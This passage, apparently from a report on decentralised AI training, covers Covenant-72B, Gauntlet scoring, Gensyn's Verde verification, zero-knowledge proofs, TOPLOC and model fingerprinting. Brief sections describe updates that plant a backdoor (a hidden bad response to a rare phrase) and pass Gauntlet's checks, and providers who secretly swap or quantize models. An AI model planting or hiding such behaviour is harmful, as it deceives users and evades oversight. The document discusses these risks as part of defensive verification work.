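1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the text, without contacting anyone.
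2. It calculates how much each weight has changed, and adds 95% of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
3. It divides these numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, whether positive or negative.
4. It rounds each of the 64 to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and uploads the result.
5. It saves everything it did not send, including the rounding errors, for the next round.
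6. All participants download the selected updates, average them and apply the same average, so their copies match again.

Let Δ be the change from local training and e the saved remainder. The participant sends S = Q(Top(0.95e + Δ)), where Top keeps the 64 largest values in each block and Q rounds them. The new remainder is 0.95e + Δ − S.

Step 5 matters because small changes can add up. Suppose a weight should move by 0.01 in every round, but only values above 0.03 are in the top 64. That weight would never move if the participant discarded the remainder. Carrying it forward lets the unsent amount grow from 0.01 to 0.0195, then 0.0285, then 0.0371, and the participant sends it in the fourth round.

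Each of the 64 values sent from a block needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Lidin and colleagues report this compression figure, which covers a single exchange. Participants also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, so the total saving over exchanging full updates at every step is about 4,400-fold.

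Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested whether a model can learn properly when participants throw away or postpone more than 98% of each update. They used models with 512 million parameters and eight workers that synchronised every 15 steps. They compared SparseLoCo with ordinary training, DiLoCo (an earlier method that exchanges full updates infrequently) and DeMo (which sends small updates at every step).

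| Method | Exchanges | Size of each update | Total per worker | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, sending 0.78% of values | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

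At the higher of the two settings, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with roughly a thousandth of the traffic. Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of values, which is between the two.

Sarfi and colleagues think the remainder does more than repair the damage from compression. DiLoCo uses momentum, which carries some of the direction of previous updates into each new one. Without momentum, DiLoCo's error rose from 2.76 to 2.87. The remainder also accumulates past changes, so it can serve much the same purpose. As evidence, they found that DiLoCo performed just as well when each worker kept its own momentum and regularly deleted the largest values from it, which made the momentum roughly like SparseLoCo's remainder.

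In the full run, participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. Training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, involved 8.3 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of computing. Much of that exchange time was due to distance. Prime Intellect reported a median exchange of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world.

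The 70 seconds are a bit hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update is still about 2 gigabytes, so at those speeds uploading one would take more than two minutes and downloading 20 would take more than ten. Perhaps the limits applied to each processor instead of each participant, or the real connections were faster. Either way, an ordinary home connection would probably not have been enough.

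### Gauntlet: paying only for useful updates

A stranger who is paid for training may be tempted to send random numbers or a copy of someone else's work. Covenant guarded against this with a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, including Steeves, introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). They first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

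In the central test, a validator measures the model's error on a random sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures the error again. The score is L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where L(θ) is the error with the current weights θ, Δ is the update, and β is a small number that keeps the trial step short. A useful update gives a positive score, while random numbers usually give a negative one.

These scores vary between rounds, even for a participant who changes nothing. The validator also has time to test only a few participants, five per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants it has tested in each round and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant who keeps outranking others gradually earns a higher rating, even if they are never compared with every competitor.

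This test alone would not catch copying, because a copied update improves the model as much as the original. So each participant also gets its own portion of text to train on, and the validator checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on random text. An honest participant's update might lower the error by 0.004 on its assigned text and 0.003 on random text, which earns it a plus. A copier's update was trained on somebody else's text, so it should help about equally on both, and the copier will collect roughly as many minuses as pluses. Gauntlet multiplies a running average of these results by the OpenSkill rating, so the copier's near-zero average keeps its final score near zero.

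Everyone else gets checks that take less computation. Participants must upload on time and in the right format, and send a few of their weights so the validator can see whether their copy of the model has drifted. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so four in a row reduce it to about a third.

In the 2025 version, pay rises with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, so someone with twice the lead earns four times as much. Someone with ten processors therefore earns more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones. The drawback is that this rule directs more of the money to people with a lot of hardware.

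Gauntlet has weaknesses, some of which Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. A participant with a good record can send one harmful update before its score falls. To limit the damage, Covenant-72B scaled each update relative to the typical size, so no single participant could dominate the average. A subtler attack would be harder to stop, because the validator measures average error on a small sample. An update that improved the model overall while teaching it a bad response to some rare phrase could plausibly pass.

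### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Covenant-72B. K2, from the open research project LLM360, has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The other two models in the comparison were INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience, both trained over the internet but only by approved participants.

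| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
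| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and lost on five, one of them by less than a point. That is a good result for a model trained on about half as much text. Its lead on MMLU, the score that attracted most of the attention, probably came more from a late change in training data than from the way the machines were connected. Before the last 14 billion tokens of training, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below LLaMA-2-70B. For this final stretch, the team switched from ordinary web text to a better mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.

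The gap between Covenant-72B and earlier internet-trained models is much larger. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and Psyche did no better than guessing. Nous Research released the version tested here while still training the model. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a series of smaller experiments to improve the next models.

Covenant also trained a chat version separately, on a further 14.8 billion tokens. The chat version scored 64.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 40.7% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B and 45.5% for that of K2. It scored lower than both on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, with 55.0% against 63.2% and 69.8%.

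So strangers' computers could produce a respectable model by the standards of 2023. Covenant-72B was never close to the leading models of 2026.

### How open the run was

Anyone could register. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants who contributed during the run. They consider this a minimum because accounts can change hands, but one person can also hold several accounts.

Far fewer took part at any one time. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. The team capped the number used at 20 and kept a few spare participants who could immediately replace any that dropped out.

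The hardware requirement kept out almost everybody else. Participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are among the most powerful AI processors. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, put the cost of renting eight at about $50 an hour and called the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz works on a competing method at Macrocosmos, another Bittensor team, but the rental costs support his claim. The run's 6,190 rounds took about 91 days in total, so one participant who stayed throughout would have spent around $109,000. All the active participants together would have spent roughly $2.7 million. That is cheap for training a model of this size, but only companies and well-funded miners, rather than hobbyists, could afford to take part.

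Participants also relied on one company, the large internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, to exchange updates. Each participant stored its updates there for the others to download. This avoided the difficulty of connecting strangers' machines directly and gave every upload a reliable timestamp. But an outage at Cloudflare, or a decision to close the accounts, would have interrupted the training.

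A validator chose whose updates went into the model. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most stake published the list of contributors and supplied the copy of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues described this as a simplification that later versions could remove. The Covenant-72B paper still describes a single validator that scores the updates, picks the contributors and announces them. Bittensor usually combines scores from several validators, but this affects pay, which is separate from the choice of updates.

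Covenant itself set the rules, and participants who disagreed could leave. It chose the model's design and the training text. When fewer people joined than it had expected, it extended the training schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the effect of each averaged update by about a third. Somebody had to make these decisions, and token holders would probably have made them badly by voting.

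Control over the finished model is much more widely spread. Covenant published the weights, including versions from partway through training, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so no one can switch the model off. Contributors earned Bittensor tokens for their work, but they have no special claim on money others make from the model.

### The distance to the leading laboratories

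A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when the computer works out the correction. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
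|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | one-eighth |
| Psyche Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | three-fifths |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.75 times |
| 100 days on a network as big as folding@home's peak | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 40 times |
| A run on a one-gigawatt site | 3 × 10²⁷ | about 6,000 times |

The last two rows use figures from Epoch AI. Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins.

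Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised models had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. Those decentralised runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, and Covenant-72B is near the top of that range. Epoch AI also found that the computing used in leading runs had recently grown fivefold each year. If that growth continued in 2026, the newest leading models used several thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

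Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre, but this seems too fast. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken about six days to train. But its training rounds included about 86 days of computing, which implies a speed closer to 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

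### Whether the gap can close

Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, four times as fast as leading runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But fast growth was easier early on because the first runs were tiny. INTELLECT-1 appeared in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, which used eight times as much computation, appeared in March 2026. This is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than that of the leading companies. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but at that pace decentralised training would never catch up.

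Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will not stop decentralised training, because developers have not yet combined all the available ways of saving it. But saving bandwidth makes training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

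The harder problem is finding enough machines. Even the largest data centre in Epoch AI's comparison had less than 2% of all AI computing capacity, so there is plenty of hardware elsewhere, but most of it is busy or belongs to companies with no reason to lend it. Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest how much hardware a network can attract. A network as big as Folding@home at its peak could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI site. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but were unlikely to reach the leading companies this decade.

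Physical limits will eventually slow the leading companies too, because processors spend more of their time moving data as more of them join a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run can't efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is some 40,000 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, so the limit does little to help decentralised networks for now.

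The leading companies can use the same techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that methods for training over slow connections help communities without a central operator, but also help large cloud companies link their own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a training run that draws ten gigawatts from a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Better communication methods make it easier for strangers to train models together, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap between those groups and the leading companies.

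### The trillion-parameter plan and what followed

After Covenant left, Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gave the date as mid-to-late May. The subnet instead finished a model with 8.6 billion parameters in August.

Teutonic also dropped joint training. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, Steeves thought the old system, which he had helped design, was too limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. In Teutonic, a miner downloads the leading model, improves it by any method and submits the result as a challenger. An evaluator tests both models on the same passages of text. The challenger replaces the leading model only if its error is lower by a clear margin that is very unlikely to be due to chance.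 At the launch in April, the owner of the leading model received all of the miners' rewards.

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 such contests between 2 June and 10 August 2026. The resulting model scored 75.3% on MMLU and beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven tests, with less than an eighth of the parameters. That is impressive, but miners chose their own training text, and the developers have not documented whether it included the test questions.

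Miners in the contest don't need fast connections, because they don't exchange updates during training. But each miner must be able to train the whole model alone, which becomes harder as models grow. Bittensor had already had this problem on subnet 9. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) says that the earlier contest there required each miner to fit an entire model on its own machine, and that winner-takes-all rewards led miners to hoard their models. Teutonic's next model is supposed to have 110 billion parameters. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, in August 2026 its parameters were random numbers and training had not begun.

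Macrocosmos, which runs subnet 9, instead divided the model itself among participants. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so a participant needs only one processor. The company's first open attempt, with 15 billion parameters in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. A year later, its Orion-100B test split a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 parts and ran three copies on 48 older processors, which rented for as little as $1.25 an hour each. Compressing the data sent between machines by a factor of 64 allowed it to reach about 65% of the speed of a data centre.

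Cruz presents this as a cheaper and more open route than Covenant's, and he has a good case on hardware. But Orion-100B was a two-day demonstration on machines Macrocosmos had rented. It trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would need nearly four years to match Covenant's total. Macrocosmos plans to add mixed hardware, then machines that can become unavailable at short notice, and only then untrusted strangers, whom Covenant allowed in from the start.

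## Gensyn: checking work done on machines no one trusts

Covenant could let strangers join its training run because Gauntlet measured whether each update improved the model. Most rented computing can't be checked so easily. A customer who pays for an answer from a large language model can't tell from the text whether a smaller model wrote it. Gensyn, a company building a network for training and running models on other people's machines, has tried to solve this problem.

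*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing. The provider could send requests to a cheaper model, skip some of the model's layers, drop the start of a long conversation or reuse an answer to a similar question. It could also quantize the model, which means rounding the weights so they take up fewer bits.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those from the original weights. Some of the mismatches may have innocent causes, since companies that route requests among several providers acknowledge that those providers quantize models to different degrees. But the customers still didn't get quite the model they had asked for.

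Training gives a dishonest machine owner even more opportunity to cheat. The owner could stop a week-long job after a day and return something plausible, or plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some chosen phrase. Customers usually rely on a provider's reputation, which helps large, well-known companies. If customers could easily check the work, the owner of an unknown machine could compete with those companies.

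### Two machines and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes Gensyn's method for checking work done on untrusted machines. It builds on refereed delegation, which the cryptographer Ran Canetti and colleagues developed for ordinary programs. Most of the researchers behind *Verde* work at Gensyn. Their co-author Joseph Bonneau is at New York University and the research arm of a16z crypto, which backs Gensyn.

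The customer gives the same job to two machines. If they return the same result, the customer accepts it. If the results differ, a referee finds out which machine is wrong. The referee can be a weak computer, such as the customer's own laptop, because it repeats only a tiny part of the work. The customer gets the right result as long as one machine is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most machines to be honest.

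The machines compare their work using hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. Two machines can therefore check whether they have identical copies of a huge model by exchanging a few dozen characters.

Suppose a training job has a million steps and the machines first differ at step 700,000. They started from the same model and ended with different ones, so the referee asks for their hashes halfway through, then halves the remaining range again and again:

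| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Range that contains the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 687,500 to 750,000 |

Twenty rounds narrow the range to a single step, because 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. A billion steps would take only 30 rounds.

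Verde uses a faster version. Each machine saves its model at, say, 100 points during training and sends all 100 hashes at once. The referee finds the first stretch where they differ, and the machines rerun that stretch, saving another 100 points within it. Three rounds are enough to search a million steps, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, and each machine repeats only about 1% of the job. But the saved points take up a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Saving 20 points at a time cuts that to a few hundred gigabytes but raises the repeated work to just over 5%.

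A single training step is still too much for a laptop, so the referee narrows the dispute again. Each step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the machines send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and recomputes only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Sometimes it doesn't have to recompute anything. For example, if the machines disagree about the model's design, the referee can look up what the customer ordered.

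The method fails if both machines return the same wrong result, because there is then no disagreement to investigate. This could happen if one person owns both machines and cheats in the same way on each, or if both are rented from the same faulty data centre. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network would need many independent participants and a way to pay them for taking part in disputes.

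Running every job twice is also expensive. A customer could instead duplicate a random tenth of the jobs and require machine operators to put up a stake that they lose if caught cheating. If an operator gains $1 from each undetected cheat and has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, the penalty must be more than $9 for cheating to lose money on average.

Lui and colleagues still list Gensyn's method as proof of learning, in which a trainer saves versions of the model along the way and a checker repeats selected stretches of the training. Arun and colleagues rejected that approach because other researchers had demonstrated practical attacks on it.

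### Why honest machines can disagree

Refereed delegation works only if honest machines get exactly the same result, and graphics processors often don't. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

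A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units that work at the same time. Different chips split it differently, so their answers can differ slightly. Either answer is usually good enough for AI, but the hashes won't match, and honest work could be mistaken for cheating.

Gensyn's solution is RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that perform additions in a fixed order on every chip. In a matrix multiplication, the processor can still calculate many entries of the result at once, but it adds up the terms of each entry one after another, which wastes some of the chip's capacity. With RepOps on Nvidia's A100 processors, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to run, and one with 8 billion took 98% longer. Fine-tuning the larger model took 126% longer. On an older T4 chip, training the smaller model took nearly five times as long as usual.

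With two machines doing the work, a customer would therefore pay for about 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as an ordinary run of the 8-billion-parameter model uses. The actual multiple is probably higher, because the tests used 32-bit numbers, while providers commonly use 16 bits or fewer to save time.

The version that Arun and colleagues tested also required each machine to work on a single processor, so it could not have checked Covenant-72B, whose participants were each expected to have at least eight. The researchers left it to later work to extend RepOps to several processors and to turn the referee into a smart contract on Ethereum, which has no built-in support for this kind of arithmetic.

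### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private numbers, such as a model's weights. The customer can check the work without a second machine or a copy of the model.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then rewrites the model's calculations as whole-number equations and answers random challenges about them. Checking a sum of a million terms takes 20 short rounds of challenges, because each round halves the number of terms left to check. A provider with a false result would almost certainly fail the challenges. In practice, the provider packages its answers into one file that anyone can check later.

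Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead at at least 10,000 times the original calculation. For training, Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Proofs that a model was run correctly have become much cheaper. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model in 41 to 50 times the time needed to produce it, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

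Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a 400-billion-parameter Llama model at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100. That speed counts the text the model reads, and by default each proof checks only the next token. Song estimates that FlashProve uses 71 to 93 times the resources of ordinary processing of the same text. Another company, Attestable, reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system as of 12 August 2026, so outsiders couldn't assess how hard the system would be to fool.

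Sable and FlashProve also prove the computations of a version of the model converted to whole numbers. In tests on Wikipedia text, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time with Sable and 7% to 9% of the time with FlashProve. The practical loss may be small, since two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But the proof applies to what customers used only if the provider serves them the converted model.

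Song's own system avoids this by checking random samples of the calculations that the provider actually ran, but this gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass.

Commercial AI services had not widely adopted zero-knowledge proofs by September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered these proofs with its models' answers.

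### Secure hardware and fingerprints

Xia and colleagues note that secure hardware is fast by comparison. Some processors, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a statement identifying the program. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from things such as timing or power use.

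That trust is harder to justify in an open network. Lui and colleagues point out that a cloud company can audit the low-level software on its machines, while a stranger could install an older version to get around the protection. Requiring particular chips also excludes people with ordinary graphics cards. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes combining secure hardware with disputes and occasional zero-knowledge proofs, so customers wouldn't depend on the chip alone.

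Fingerprinting a model's internal values requires no special chip. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known version, *TOPLOC*, mostly at Prime Intellect. A model produces thousands of internal values for each token it writes. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values from the last layer and their positions. TOPLOC stores these as a polynomial, a formula for a curve through those points. The polynomial takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the values from an 8-billion-parameter model. In a test on a 13-billion-parameter model, fingerprinting added 0.26 milliseconds per token.

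A checker then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is much quicker than writing the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. The comparison also tolerates small rounding differences, which barely affect the largest values. Across different processors and software, honest runs differed in the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. When they secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed. TOPLOC detected every substituted model and altered prompt in their tests, with no false alarms.

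But a provider could write the text with a cheap model, then run the expensive model over it once to produce genuine fingerprints. TOPLOC would miss this, and it also has trouble detecting slight changes to a prompt or a model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that should make it harder to pass off a cheap model's text this way. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the provider and checker agree on the random numbers in advance. The checker can then test the text itself, because the model the provider claims to have used would have chosen almost exactly the same tokens with those numbers. This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens and added no overhead for the provider. Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights, so a customer can't use them on a closed model.

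*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical test of fingerprints. Prime Intellect trained a model on answers from untrusted machines and used TOPLOC to check those answers up to 100 times faster than the machines could generate them. Checkers picked answers unpredictably, and invalid work brought penalties.

| Method | Cost | What the customer relies on | What a passed check supports |
|---|---|---|---|
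| Verde | About 4 to 4.5 times one ordinary run of an 8-billion-parameter model | At least one honest machine | The agreed program gave exactly this result |
| Cryptographic proofs | 41 to 93 times the work of running a model; about 1,000 times for a fine-tuning step | Cryptography and a correct translation of the model into equations | The committed whole-number model gave this result |
| Secure hardware | Fast, but needs particular chips | The chip maker and the security of the chip | The named program ran on a genuine chip |
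| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus the check | A checker with the weights, and well-chosen limits | The internal values closely match the named model's |

Verde has the strongest case of the four for training on strangers' machines, because it gives an exact answer without special chips or a thousandfold increase in computation. For running a model with public weights, fingerprints take far less computation than proofs or a second full run and work on ordinary chips, so a customer would need a strong reason to use anything else.

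### A faithful run can give a bad answer

These methods can show that a provider ran the right program, but not that the answer is good. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, a valid proof shows only that the model produced that date. If a customer supplies training data that someone has tampered with, Verde will confirm that both machines trained correctly on the tampered data.

Bittensor's validators have the opposite problem, because they score the answer but usually can't tell how the miner produced it. That is fine for a customer who only wants positions from a football video, but a hospital whose regulator has approved one particular model needs to know that this model read the scan.

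### Gensyn in 2026

Gensyn auctioned tokens before its main network opened. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026), the auction began on 15 December 2025 and offered 300 million tokens, 3% of the total supply. Gensyn gave users of its test network priority and bonus tokens.

Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026) reports that the main network opened on 22 April 2026 and the token launched a week later, with about 13% of the supply in circulation. The company had raised more than $80 million from investors. BlockEden.xyz put the market value of the circulating tokens at about $71.6 million in early May, roughly 3% of Bittensor's.

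Gensyn's first flagship application, Delphi, is a prediction market where people trade on the answer to a question and an AI model determines the correct answer. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* quotes Gensyn's co-founder Ben Fielding as saying that the decisions "can be fully audited and verified". Nobody can change the model's weights once they are set, and anyone can rerun its reasoning on different hardware and get an identical result. This is a sensible use of reproducible computing, because traders have money at stake and would otherwise have to trust whoever ran the model. But if the model misreads a news report, every rerun will produce the same wrong verdict.

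Gensyn told The Block that Delphi had recorded "millions" in trading volume on the test network. This is weak evidence of demand, since Gensyn itself described the main network as the stage for "operating with real value". There is also little public evidence that customers are paying strangers to train models through Gensyn, which is the business Verde was designed for.

The network also didn't start out with shared control. Before the main network opened, only invited people could create Delphi markets, though anyone could trade and Gensyn planned to widen access. Own Your Mind, an anonymous scorecard from the same period, reported that the team controlled governance and that insiders had been allocated 54.6% of the tokens. The scorecard is a weak source, and the arrangements may have changed since. Verification could help owners of unknown machines earn money from AI work, but it doesn't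 give them a vote on the network's rules.

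## Sentient and Pluralis: two ways to own a model jointly

Anyone can copy a downloadable model's weights and run them without paying, so a share in such a model gives no control over its use or income. Covenant-72B's contributors are in this position. Sellers on SingularityNET avoid the problem by keeping their models private, but each model then belongs to its developer alone.

Sentient and Pluralis both want many people to own one model and earn from it. Sentient lets copies circulate and tries to recognise the unlicensed ones. Pluralis splits the weights among participants so nobody has a whole model to copy.

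### A model that asks for permission

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) set out Sentient's approach in *OML*, which stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Several of them work at the Sentient Foundation and the rest at American universities. In the ideal version, a hospital could run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Each question would need a permission code from the model's owner, who could charge for it. Without a valid code, the model would give poor answers.

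"Loyal" here means loyal to the model's owner rather than to the person asking the question. The model enforces policies set by the owner, who could refuse codes for forbidden uses. Enforcing these policies is hard to combine with privacy, because if the hospital sends only a hash of its question, the owner can turn away a customer but can't recognise a harmful request.

The check is also hard to enforce, because someone who has the weights can find a simple check and delete it. Full encryption would prevent this, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that it often makes a model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Secure hardware is faster but requires trust in the chip maker. Scrambling the program takes little compute but has not been proven secure.

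They also proved that perfect protection is impossible, because a customer with enough permitted answers can train a copy of the model on them. By their formula, a customer who accepts twice the error in the copy needs about a quarter as many answers. Pluralis has the same problem, since its customers would collect answers too.

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, lets a model answer everyone and is designed to detect unlicensed use afterwards. They call this "next-day security". Their definition of loyalty requires blocking a forbidden answer before it appears, which OML 1.0 can't do.

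### Secret questions with telltale answers

OML 1.0 relies on fingerprints, which are secret pairs of questions and answers and are unrelated to TOPLOC's fingerprints. Before releasing a copy of the model, the owner trains it to give a particular answer to each secret question. If a website later gives those answers, it is probably running the model.

Good pairs are hard to design. A host can easily filter out gibberish questions. Ordinary questions with random answers are harder to spot, but they damage the model because it has to be trained to give answers to which it assigned a very low probability.

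Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers that were plausible but uncommon. Their method ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely words that together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. If the question is what to plant against a sunny wall, and "roses", "tomatoes" and "lavender" cover the first 80%, the secret answer might be "figs". On average, the original model gave the chosen answer 1.4% of the time.

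Another model might also suggest figs, so a single match means little. But if a suspect model gives the expected answer to 60 of 100 secret questions, then under the researchers' formula, the chance of a coincidence is below one in a million.

They tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. To limit the damage, they pulled the weights back towards their original values during training and mixed in the model's own ordinary text. They then trained the model further on a standard set of instructions, as a host might, and counted the surviving pairs. These are the results with 1,024 pairs:

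| Secret answers | Measures to limit damage | Score on general tests | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The protective measures improved quality but made the pairs easier to forget. The share that survived also fell as the researchers added pairs, though more than 60% of 8,192 pairs still survived. The model could hold 24,576 pairs, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, without a significant drop in quality.

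Owners need many question-and-answer pairs because using one as evidence may reveal it, and hosts can then block that question. Owners also need to put different pairs in different copies to trace a leak to its source. Hosts who compare their copies may notice where the answers differ, so Nasery and colleagues put each pair in about a quarter of 2,048 copies, chosen at random. With about 500 pairs in each copy, they could nearly always identify at least one of three colluding hosts.

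Larger groups of colluding hosts are harder to catch. The number of pairs required by the researchers' guarantee grows with 2^K × K^(K+1), where K is the number of colluding hosts, so going from three to four raises it about 25-fold. A bigger group also has to run more models for every answer, which makes cheating more expensive. The researchers did not test hosts who both collude and retrain their copies, leaving that to later work.

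### From a match to a payment

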